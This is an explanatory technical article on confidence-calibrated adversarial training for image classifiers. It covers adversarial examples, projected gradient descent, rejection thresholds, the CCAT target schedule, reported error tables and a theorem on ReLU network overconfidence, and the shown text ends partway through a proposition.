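# Confidence-calibrated adversarial training: teaching a classifier to be unsure about perturbed inputs

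## What are adversarial examples, and why train a classifier to be unsure about them?

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains image classifiers to withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced it in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (ICML 2020). CCAT trains a classifier to output low confidence on a tampered image, so that a simple threshold can reject it, whereas the usual defense trains the classifier to label the image correctly. Stutz and colleagues reported that CCAT also protected against kinds of tampering that never appeared in training, where the usual defense does badly.

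### Scores, probabilities and confidence

A classifier with K classes turns an image x into K numbers, one per class, which practitioners call logits. Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a network that tells cats, dogs and foxes apart outputs the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label is "cat" and the confidence is 0.844. Confidence here means the largest class probability, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). With K classes, it cannot fall below 1/K, the value it takes when all classes tie. MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale) and CIFAR-10 (small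 colour photographs), two datasets used throughout this literature, both have ten classes, so a completely undecided classifier has a confidence of 0.1 on either.

Softmax produces a set of probabilities for any input, even one that resembles nothing in the training data. The largest probability may not be a meaningful measure of the classifier's confidence, and most of what follows depends on whether it is.

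### Small changes, wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph and changed the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The pattern moved each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses the same picture to introduce the subject.

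To state how slight a change is, researchers use an Lp norm, a measure of its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. L0 is the number of pixels changed, L1 the sum of the absolute changes, L2 their Euclidean length, and L∞ the largest change to any one pixel value. Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and two ways of altering it:

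| Altered image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.90 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| 0.29, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An L∞ budget of 0.03 permits the three small nudges and forbids the single large one, while an L0 budget of one pixel does the reverse. The norm and budget together usually make up the threat model, the set of changes the attacker may use. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use these norms because they are easy to state and optimise against.

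Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by ε times the number of pixel values times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32, in three colours). With an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.03, the score rises by about 9, far more than the gap of 2 between "cat" and "dog" above. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. The success of their attack, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, supports this.

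You can't tell from an ordinary network's confidence that an attack has fooled it. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, the one-step attack made one network mislabel 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Adversarial training

The standard defense is adversarial training: generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work starts from, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

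$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label of image x, and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the most damaging change within the budget, while the defender solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

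Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in its direction.
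4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, then compute a new gradient and repeat.

The MNIST experiments used 40 rounds with steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven rounds with steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, so the budget is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images.

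This greatly improved accuracy under attack. An MNIST network without the defense dropped to 6.4% accuracy under the one-step attack, whereas the adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% under the strongest attack. These accuracies are upper limits, since a better search might find adversarial examples that the attack missed. On MNIST, running the attack 20 times for 100 rounds each, instead of once for 40 rounds, lowered the measured accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

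### What adversarial training leaves unsolved

The 2019 first version of the CCAT paper, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, opens with two criticisms of adversarial training. One is that the robustness ends roughly at the training budget, because the min-max formula minimizes the loss only for perturbations within that budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their MNIST network, trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, dropped sharply shortly beyond that value.

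Adversarial training can also fail when the attacker uses a different norm from the one used in training, though the early evidence was mixed. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network also resisted fairly large L2 changes, at least when the attacker used PGD. Stutz (2022) reviewed the later literature in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, and concluded that adversarial training protects only against the type of adversarial example used in training. Training on several types at once widens the coverage, but robustness still generalises poorly to types left out.

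The other complaint is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of test images correctly after normal training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. On MNIST the drop was slight, from 99.2% to 98.8%. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Some have argued that robustness and accuracy conflict in principle, and others that robust training just needs more data. Stutz also sees no inherent conflict. Even if more data would remove the trade-off, anyone training on a fixed dataset still faces it.

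### The option to refuse

Both complaints concern classifiers that must always answer, but some inputs have no good answer. Mądry and colleagues mention an extreme example: an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can recover the original label from that grey picture, so requiring the correct label against such an attacker is pointless, and declining to answer would be sensible.

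A classifier with a reject option returns its label only if its confidence is at least a threshold τ, which the designer picks. What happens to a rejected input depends on the application. In Guo and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car falls back on its other sensors, and a diagnosis system hands the case to a doctor. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022) presents rejection as a complement to ordinary robustness, with confidence as the usual proxy for certainty.

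The rule also rejects some clean images, because their confidence falls below τ. It works only if attacked images get lower confidence than clean ones, and the 97.6% above shows that ordinary training does not ensure this. Early adversarial training only partly solved the problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on their one-step attack, the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

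### Two predecessors

In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) argued that the stronger min-max version should do better. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of at least p, at most 1 − p remains for the correct class, so the loss is at least −log(1 − p). They showed that if the network's average worst-case loss is ρ, an attacker can find a wrong label with confidence p or more on at most a fraction ρ / (−log(1 − p)) of images. For a mediocre network with ρ = 0.5, this bound is 72% at p = 0.5 but only 11% at p = 0.99, so the network may often be wrong but can only rarely be wrong with high confidence.

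To test this, they took Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 images that it classified correctly, and rejected every input with confidence below 0.90. The attack was designed around this rule and searched for the most confident wrong label it could reach. At an L∞ budget of 0.010, rejection cut the share of images with a successful attack from 11% to 2.2%, while the network still accepted 86.7% of the clean images. On a normally trained network, the same rule cut the share only from 99.3% to 99.1%.

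At 0.030, about the budget used in training, the benefit nearly disappeared, with 34.7% before rejection and 29.7% after. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowered the figure after rejection to 16.0%, but also rejected almost a quarter of the clean images. Wu and colleagues suspected that requiring correct labels throughout so large a region was too strict. They suggested requiring them only in a small trusted neighbourhood and encouraging low confidence outside it, which is close to what CCAT does.

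Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, also sought low confidence, but on inputs that look nothing like the training data. They proved that a common type of network can be highly confident on such inputs, and proposed two remedies. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) mixes noise images into the training set and penalises the network for any confidence above uniform on them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) uses PGD to search around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and applies the penalty there.

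Both methods brought a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on plain noise down to 0.100, the minimum. The search made a difference on noise that an attacker had optimised for high confidence, where the CEDA network still averaged 0.985 and the ACET network averaged 0.112. Neither method raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images. More surprisingly, ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from real test images, from 1.000 to 0.633 on CIFAR-10, although its training included no such examples. This was not yet a usable defense, because confidence separated those adversarial examples from clean images with a score of only 0.512, where 0.5 is chance.

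CCAT applies the penalty to perturbed training images instead of noise, so the network learns to have low confidence where adversarial examples lie. Matthias Hein is an author of both papers, and their methods are similar. In each, an attack searches for inputs on which the network is wrongly confident, and training then pushes the predicted probabilities for those inputs toward a uniform distribution.

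### What "calibrated" means here

The word "calibrated" in the method's name can mislead, because in statistics and most of machine learning it describes a classifier whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, Guo and colleagues write that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability of a correct label, given a confidence of p, should equal p for every p. They found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated.

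In CCAT's name, "calibrated" refers to distance from the clean image. Confidence should be high on the clean image and fall toward the uniform level as the perturbation grows. A network can meet this requirement without being calibrated in Guo and colleagues' statistical sense, and vice versa. Suppose it outputs a confidence of about 0.1 on 100 heavily perturbed images, and its top class is correct for 50 of them. It is badly underconfident by Guo and colleagues' standard, but it meets CCAT's requirement. Their definition also averages over naturally occurring inputs, which don't include deliberately attacked images, so a network could satisfy it perfectly and still give adversarial examples a confidence of 97%. A confidence of 0.7 from a CCAT network is therefore best read as a score to compare with the threshold τ, not as a 70% chance that the label is right.

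## How does confidence-calibrated adversarial training work?

Like ordinary adversarial training, CCAT uses an attack to perturb training images and then trains the network on the results. It differs in what the attack searches for and in what the network learns to output on the perturbed images. Stutz and colleagues give the procedure as a short algorithm.

### One training step

Each step starts with a random batch of labelled images, 100 of them in the experiments. Half go to the attack and half stay clean. For every image x in the attacked half, with correct label y, the attack searches within the L∞ budget ε for the change that gives some wrong class the highest probability:

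$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; p_k(x+\delta)$$

The algorithm then measures the size of this change and converts it into a weight λ:

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta^*\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

λ is 1 for an unchanged image and 0 for one on which the attack has used the whole budget. The exponent ρ, which the designer picks, sets how fast λ falls in between. (It is unrelated to the ρ in Wu and colleagues' bound.) Next, the algorithm mixes two sets of probabilities into a target for the network. One set puts everything on the correct label, and the other gives each of the K classes the same 1/K:

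$$\tilde{y}_k = \lambda \, [k = y] + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Here [k = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Finally, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights θ to lower the total loss over the batch of B images:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B/2} L(\theta, x_b+\delta^*_b, \tilde{y}_b) \; + \sum_{b=B/2+1}^{B} L(\theta, x_b, y_b)$$

L is the cross-entropy in both sums. When the target ỹ spreads over several classes, it is −Σ ỹ_k log p_k, which is lowest when the network's probabilities p equal the target.

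With λ fixed at 1 and the usual attack, CCAT would be adversarial training on batches of half clean and half adversarial examples. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In CCAT, the attacker raises the probability of a wrong class while the defender lowers the cross-entropy against the mixed target, so they optimise different quantities.

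### How the target falls with distance

With ten classes, ρ = 10 and an attack that uses a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9^10, or about 0.349. The remaining 0.651 spreads equally over the ten classes, so each wrong class gets 0.065 and the correct class gets 0.349 + 0.065 = 0.414. The table repeats this calculation for other distances and includes ρ = 1 for comparison.

| Share of budget used | λ (ρ = 10) | Correct class (ρ = 10) | Each wrong class (ρ = 10) | Correct class (ρ = 1) |
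|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 0.910 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 | 0.820 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With ρ = 1, the target probability of the correct class falls linearly as the perturbation grows, and it is still above one half at half the budget. With ρ = 10, nearly all of the drop happens in the first fifth of the budget, and the target is almost flat after that.

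On CIFAR-10 that first fifth is very narrow. The budget is 0.03, and the smallest change an 8-bit image can record is 1/255 (about 0.004), which is 13% of the budget. Changing a single pixel value by one such step lowers the target for the correct class to 0.32, and changing it by two steps lowers the target to 0.14. On MNIST, where the budget is ten times as large, one step lowers the target only to 0.89.

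Because the distance is the L∞ norm, an image with one value changed by 0.03 gets the same target as an image with all 3,072 values changed by 0.03.

The correct class leads each wrong class by exactly λ. At half the budget, with ρ = 10, that lead is 0.001, so the target says almost nothing about which label is right. The loss shows how far this departs from ordinary adversarial training. Suppose the attack has used the whole budget, which makes the target 0.1 for every class, and compare three possible outputs:

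| Network's output | CCAT loss | Ordinary adversarial training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 on the correct class, 0.01 on each other class | 4.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.91 on one wrong class, 0.01 on each other class | 4.15 | 4.61 |
| 0.10 on every class | 2.30 | 2.30 |

When a network classifies a heavily perturbed image correctly and with high confidence, ordinary adversarial training assigns almost no loss. CCAT assigns the same loss as for an equally confident mistake, and the undecided output has the lowest possible loss. CCAT therefore trains the network not to answer confidently on heavily perturbed images, even when its answer is correct.

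### The difference from label smoothing

Stutz and colleagues compare the target to label smoothing, a common training technique that also mixes the correct label with the uniform distribution. Label smoothing gives the correct label the same weight for every training image. With a weight of 0.9 and ten classes, its target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

CCAT differs in two ways. Clean images keep their full label, because λ is 1 at zero distance, and the weight for each attacked image depends on how far the attack moved it. With a fixed weight for attacked images, a barely changed image would get the same target as one changed as much as the budget allows. The target would then jump at the smallest perturbation, and training would not teach the network to lower its confidence gradually with distance.

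### The attack inside the training loop

The usual PGD attack raises the cross-entropy by lowering the probability of the correct class. Against a classifier that can reject inputs, this can favour a change that gets the image rejected over one that gets it misclassified. Suppose one change leaves 0.05 on the correct class and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong classes, about 0.106 each. Another leaves 0.30 on the correct class and puts 0.70 on a single wrong class. The cross-entropy is 3.00 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so the usual attack would choose the first. But a classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.4 would reject the first image and accept the second, with its wrong label. CCAT's attack would choose the second change because it directly maximises the probability of a wrong class.

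At every step, the attack recomputes which wrong class is most probable, so it can switch classes partway through. It needs one run per image, whereas attacking each wrong class separately would take nine.

The search is PGD with momentum and backtracking, and it runs for 40 steps during training. Momentum averages each new direction with the direction of earlier steps, weighting the new one by 0.1 and the old one by 0.9, which smooths out zigzags. Backtracking runs the network on the new image after every move. If the wrong-class probability has dropped, the attack undoes the move and divides the step size by 1.5.

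The attack returns the best image it found, which may not be the last one. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stutz and colleagues plotted the progress of 40-step attacks on ten images from SVHN, a ten-class dataset of photographed house numbers. With momentum and backtracking, the attack reached higher wrong-class probabilities in fewer steps and stopped oscillating. This efficiency matters in training because every batch needs new attacks. Finding the worst cases for the finished networks took far more than 40 steps.

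The attack starts sometimes from the clean image and sometimes from a random point. Stutz and colleagues choose the random point by drawing a random direction and then a distance, with every distance from zero to ε equally likely. If they instead drew a separate random change for each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest change would almost always be within 1% of the limit, so nearly every random start would be at the edge of the budget.

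Even so, four out of five random starts lie beyond the first fifth of the budget, where a network that has learned the ρ = 10 target is almost uniformly unsure. Confidence barely changes there, so the gradient gives little guidance. Starting at the clean image puts the search next to the region where confidence changes fastest, which is probably why these starts also worked better against the finished networks.

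The training attack uses a step size of 0.05 in the 2019 version of the paper and 0.005 in the published version. Momentum makes the first few moves smaller than the step size. If the gradient kept its sign and the attack accepted every move, a pixel value would reach the limit of 0.03 after four steps with a step size of 0.05 and after thirteen with 0.005. With the smaller step size, the attack therefore tries more points well within the limit, where λ is between 0 and 1.

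### Why half of each batch stays clean

CCAT needs the clean half because, as Stutz and colleagues point out, training on the attacked images alone would not teach the network to predict correct labels. In ordinary adversarial training the clean half is optional, and including it usually improves accuracy on clean images but reduces robustness somewhat.

If every attack used the full budget, every target would be uniform, and a network that output 0.1 for all ten classes on any image would reach the lowest possible loss on the attacked half. On the clean half, that network would have a loss of 2.30 per image, while a network that has learned the labels can get close to zero. The network therefore learns to recognise the classes from the clean images and learns where to stop being confident from the attacked ones. The targets for attacks that end very near the clean image still carry some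 information about the label, but with ρ = 10 that information is almost gone after a fifth of the budget.

Keeping both halves in the same batch also has a practical benefit. The networks in these experiments use batch normalization, which rescales their internal values by the mean and spread over the current batch. Because the mean and spread can differ between clean and attacked images, the network would rescale the two differently during training if they came in separate batches, even though it applies one fixed rescaling to all images at test time.

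### What the training costs

The attack uses almost all of the compute. Each attack step takes a forward pass and a backward pass for the gradient, and backtracking adds another forward pass. When Stutz and colleagues compared attacks using equal compute, they matched 40 steps with backtracking to 60 without, which treats forward and backward passes as equally expensive to compute.

On that count, attacking one image takes about 120 passes, and the training update takes another two. CCAT attacks only half of the images, so it averages about 62 passes per image, roughly 31 times as many as normal training. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary adversarial training took the same number of passes because it used the same number of attack steps, the same momentum and backtracking, and the same half-clean batches. If it had attacked every image, it would have taken about twice as many. Mądry and colleagues'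 recipe for CIFAR-10, which runs seven plain steps on every image, takes only about 16 passes per image, a quarter of CCAT's figure. The difference comes from the length of the attack, because λ and the mixed target take almost no compute to calculate.

### How much the choice of ρ matters

Stutz and colleagues trained a network for each of several values of ρ and attacked them all with the confidence-maximising attack at the training budget of 0.03. The table gives the error in percent, with and without rejection. With rejection, the threshold accepts 99% of the correctly classified clean images. The row for ordinary adversarial training comes from the fuller table in the 2019 version.

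| Training | SVHN, with rejection | SVHN, without | CIFAR-10, with rejection | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 54.9 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 43.0 | 82.4 | 72.4 | 95.3 |
| CCAT, ρ = 2 | 44.2 | 79.6 | 70.6 | 95.1 |
| CCAT, ρ = 4 | 35.8 | 80.4 | 66.3 | 93.5 |
| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 32.8 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 94.1 |
| CCAT, ρ = 8 | 42.3 | 84.6 | 65.3 | 93.2 |
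| CCAT, ρ = 10 | 38.5 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |
| CCAT, ρ = 12 | 36.3 | 81.8 | 63.0 | 96.6 |

According to the 2019 text, the error with rejection improves continuously up to ρ = 10 and then levels off. That roughly fits CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 72.4% to 63.0%. It doesn't fit SVHN, where the error fluctuates and is lowest at ρ = 6. Stutz and colleagues still chose ρ = 10 for SVHN because it worked much better against attacks with larger perturbation budgets than the one used in training.

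These differences are hard to interpret precisely. The attacks covered 1,000 test images, so sampling alone makes each figure for error with rejection uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and retraining the networks would add more variation. The main results also used the same 1,000 images, which may make the chosen ρ look slightly better than it is. It is also unclear how long the attack ran, because the same figures are labelled as the result of 1,000 steps in the published version and 2,000 in the 2019 version. A fairly steep fall in confidence seems to help on CIFAR-10, but the table gives little reason to prefer ρ = 10 to 8 or 12.

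In the 2019 version, the CIFAR-10 threshold was about 0.3 for ρ = 1 and 0.4 for ρ = 10. If a network matched its targets exactly, its confidence would fall below the threshold once the perturbation reached 78% of the budget with ρ = 1, but only 10% with ρ = 10. The network therefore has to learn confident, correct labels over most of the budget with ρ = 1, much as in ordinary adversarial training, but only very close to the clean image with ρ = 10.

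### Without rejection, little protection remains

The columns without rejection show that CCAT's robustness depends almost entirely on the threshold. At ρ = 10, its error under attack was 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10 when it had to classify every input. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be wrong 90% of the time. Removing the option to reject raised the error of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only from 60.9% to 61.3%.

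This follows from the target, which is uniform at the full budget for every value of ρ in the table. No class has a lead there, so any small departure from uniformity decides the label. An attacker who doesn't have to worry about confidence can use perturbations of that size. Changing ρ changes the perturbation size at which the network's confidence drops, but it can't restore the correct labels at the full budget.

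In the 2019 version, Stutz and colleagues tested the new attack without the new target by running adversarial training with the confidence-maximising attack but keeping the correct labels as targets. The error with rejection was 52.5% on SVHN and 61.5% on CIFAR-10, close to that of ordinary adversarial training. Changing the attack alone therefore had very little effect, and the mixed target accounts for most of CCAT's behaviour.

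In the 2019 version, Stutz and colleagues also tried a second formula for the weight, λ = e^(−ρ‖δ‖∞), which never reaches zero. The published version keeps only the power formula given above, although their released code allows other schedules. On MNIST, with ρ = 7 and a budget of 0.3, the exponential formula gives the correct class a target probability of 0.21 at the largest allowed perturbation, and each other class 0.09. Its error after rejection on MNIST was 5.7%, compared with 17.3% for the power formula with ρ = 10. Stutz and colleagues suggested that the remaining bias toward the correct label helped, though the power formula did better on MNIST against several kinds of attack not used in training.

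On CIFAR-10 the budget is so small that the same exponential formula hardly lowers the target, so the correct class still gets 0.83 at the edge of the budget. This is close to ordinary adversarial training, and without rejection the results fell between those of CCAT with the power formula and ordinary adversarial training. The error under attack was 77.4%, compared with 95.0% and 61.3% respectively, and the error on clean images was 13.2%, compared with 10.1% and 16.6%. With rejection, the error under attack was 68.6%, worse than for either of the other two.

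## Why should low confidence extend further than high confidence, at less cost in accuracy?

CCAT's loss constrains the network only on the training images and within the L∞ budget ε around each one, a region called the ε-ball. An attacker with a larger budget or a different norm can leave all of these balls and reach images where the loss does not constrain the network's output. Stutz and colleagues argue that the output should stay uncertain there, and separately that CCAT should reduce accuracy on clean images less than ordinary adversarial training does.

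### Continuing a prediction past the edge of the ball

Ordinary adversarial training requires a confident, correct label throughout each ball. Suppose the network continues this pattern outward from a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 7. Somewhere between the two images, high confidence in "2" has to change to high confidence in "7", and an attacker who gets just past that point obtains a confident wrong label. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why adversarial examples often lie just outside the training budget. A uniform prediction avoids this problem because the network can extend it outward from both images and the predictions still agree where they meet.

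The target's steep early drop should help low confidence extend beyond the ball. With ρ = 10, the target is almost flat over the outer half of the ball, so a network that continues the trend it learned there will still have low confidence past the edge. With ρ = 1, the target for the correct class is still falling at the edge. If that trend continued, the probability of some other class would have to rise.

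Stutz and colleagues also point out that training does not push the network's predictions away from uniform outside the ball, but it does not keep them uniform there either. They present the spread of low confidence beyond the ball as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the extrapolation may be imperfect, so the evidence for it has to come from how trained networks behave.

### What the plots show

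To look at this directly, they took the first ten test images of SVHN and the first five of CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran a 1,000-step attack, starting from the clean image, to find a confident wrong label within the perturbation budget of 0.03. They then plotted the probabilities of all ten classes along the line from the clean image through the attacked one, continuing beyond the budget. The adversarially trained network usually changed its label, sometimes within the budget and sometimes beyond it, and was highly confident throughout. The CCAT network's probabilities usually became almost uniform after a small step and stayed that way beyond the budget, with a few exceptions.

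They also blended pairs of MNIST test digits, such as a 2 and a 7, in gradually changing proportions. The adversarially trained network gave confident labels even to half-and-half blends that look like neither digit. The CCAT network was confident only when the blend was close to one of the original digits.

The middle of such a line is outside the training balls. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the nearest training image with a different label. On MNIST the smallest such distance was 0.737, so the midpoint between two digits with different labels is at least about 0.37 from each, while the training budget is 0.3. The blends therefore show low confidence extending past the ball, at least along the plotted lines.

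### Why a few lines are weak evidence

The attacker can change each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image independently, so fifteen lines through that space leave almost all of it unexamined. If one direction in a hundred led to a confident wrong label, fifteen random directions would have an 86% chance of missing all such directions, while an attacker needs to find only one.

The plotted directions are better than random ones because an attack chose them while looking for high confidence. But the attack ran only once, from one starting point, and Stutz and colleagues caution that these directions need not lead to successful or high-confidence adversarial examples. Confidence may also be low along a line just because the search got stuck in a nearly flat region. Attacks with more restarts found confident wrong labels away from such lines.

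The argument is also hard to reconcile with CCAT's accuracy on clean test images. Two different photographs almost always differ by much more than 0.03 in at least one pixel value, so nearly every clean test image is also outside all the training balls. If a CCAT network's predictions were uniform everywhere outside them, it would reject the clean test images too. But it classifies about 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, mostly with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

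The network extends high confidence to new natural images and low confidence to attacked ones. Distance from the training data can't explain this, since both kinds of image are far from it. More likely, the network has learned to recognise a feature that attacked images share. If so, how far its low confidence extends depends on whether new attacks produce the same feature, which is hard to predict from the geometry alone.

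### A theorem that points the other way

In the paper that introduced CEDA and ACET, Hein and colleagues also proved that for a large class of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence increases as inputs move far from the data. A ReLU outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so it is linear on each side of zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

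The proof follows a straight line outward from the origin:

1. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a fixed direction.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can never come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so after some point the line stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, each logit is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant.
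4. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the top logit and every other one grows without limit, and softmax turns this into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose that in the last region the logits for cat, dog and fox are 0.5α, 0.3α + 1 and 0.2α + 1:

| α | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | dog | 0.425 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | cat | 0.665 |
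| 50 | 25 | 16 | 11 | cat | 0.9999 |

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes for every pixel within a region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and say that nobody knows how to train a network to violate it in all of the outermost regions. A network would have to do so to keep its predictions uniform at every distance, since all ten classes would need the same slopes in those regions. They also point out that a reject option doesn't help, because confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

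CCAT changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so the theorem applies to CCAT networks built from ReLUs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the result as established and stresses that it is specific to ReLUs. Other architectures can behave in the opposite way. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, where each training point's contribution to the logits fades with distance, the probabilities become almost uniform far from the data. CCAT is meant to produce this behaviour through training.

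### Why the range of pixel values matters

The theorem relies on scaling an input without limit, which isn't possible for images. Multiplying an image by α brightens it until its brightest pixel value reaches the maximum of 1, and scaling it further no longer gives a valid image. The outermost regions may lie entirely beyond that limit. There is still plenty of room for low confidence to fail among valid images, because two of them can be up to 1 apart in the L∞ norm, which is 33 times the training budget on CIFAR-10 and about three times the budget on MNIST.

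Hein and colleagues tested how much the limit helps. They multiplied each of 10,000 random noise images by the smallest factor that brought the classifier's confidence to 99.9%, which usually pushed pixel values above 1. They moved those values back into the valid range and counted how many images the classifier still labelled with more than 95% confidence. They compared normal training with ACET, which penalises confidence around noise images.

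| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, normal training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 |
| Still above 95% in the valid range, normal training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Still above 95% in the valid range, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% |

The limited pixel range did almost nothing to prevent overconfidence in the normally trained networks. It helped only in combination with training for low confidence, and on SVHN half of the images remained overconfident even then. High confidence eventually returned in every case, as the theorem requires, but ACET pushed it further out, and on MNIST it was too far out to matter in practice. CCAT might have a similar effect, because it also trains for uniform outputs, but these measurements are for ACET. They are also weak evidence about an attacker who searches near a real photograph instead of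 brightening noise.

More recent work is somewhat encouraging for inputs that nobody has optimised. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by new users. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the output usually came to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so it is uniform if the classes are equally common.

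Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants built into the network dominate its output. This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and blurring or redrawing a photograph keeps its pixel values in the normal range.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial examples. When they attacked an MNIST network with the one-step attack, its outputs were further from the class frequencies than on clean digits, and the signals inside the network were stronger. They suggest that the attack finds inputs that align unusually well with the network's weights. The natural tendency toward uncertainty is therefore least dependable on the inputs CCAT is meant to handle, so training has to supply the missing uncertainty.

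### Two points within one budget of each other

The argument about accuracy starts from a conflict that can arise in ordinary adversarial training. If the ball around one image contains a clean image of another class, training assigns two different labels to the same input. Stutz and colleagues prove a result about the simplest such case in their Proposition 1. The input is a single number with two possible values: x = 0, which occurs with probability p₀ and always has label 2, and x = ε, which always has label 1. A classifier can therefore label every clean input correctly.

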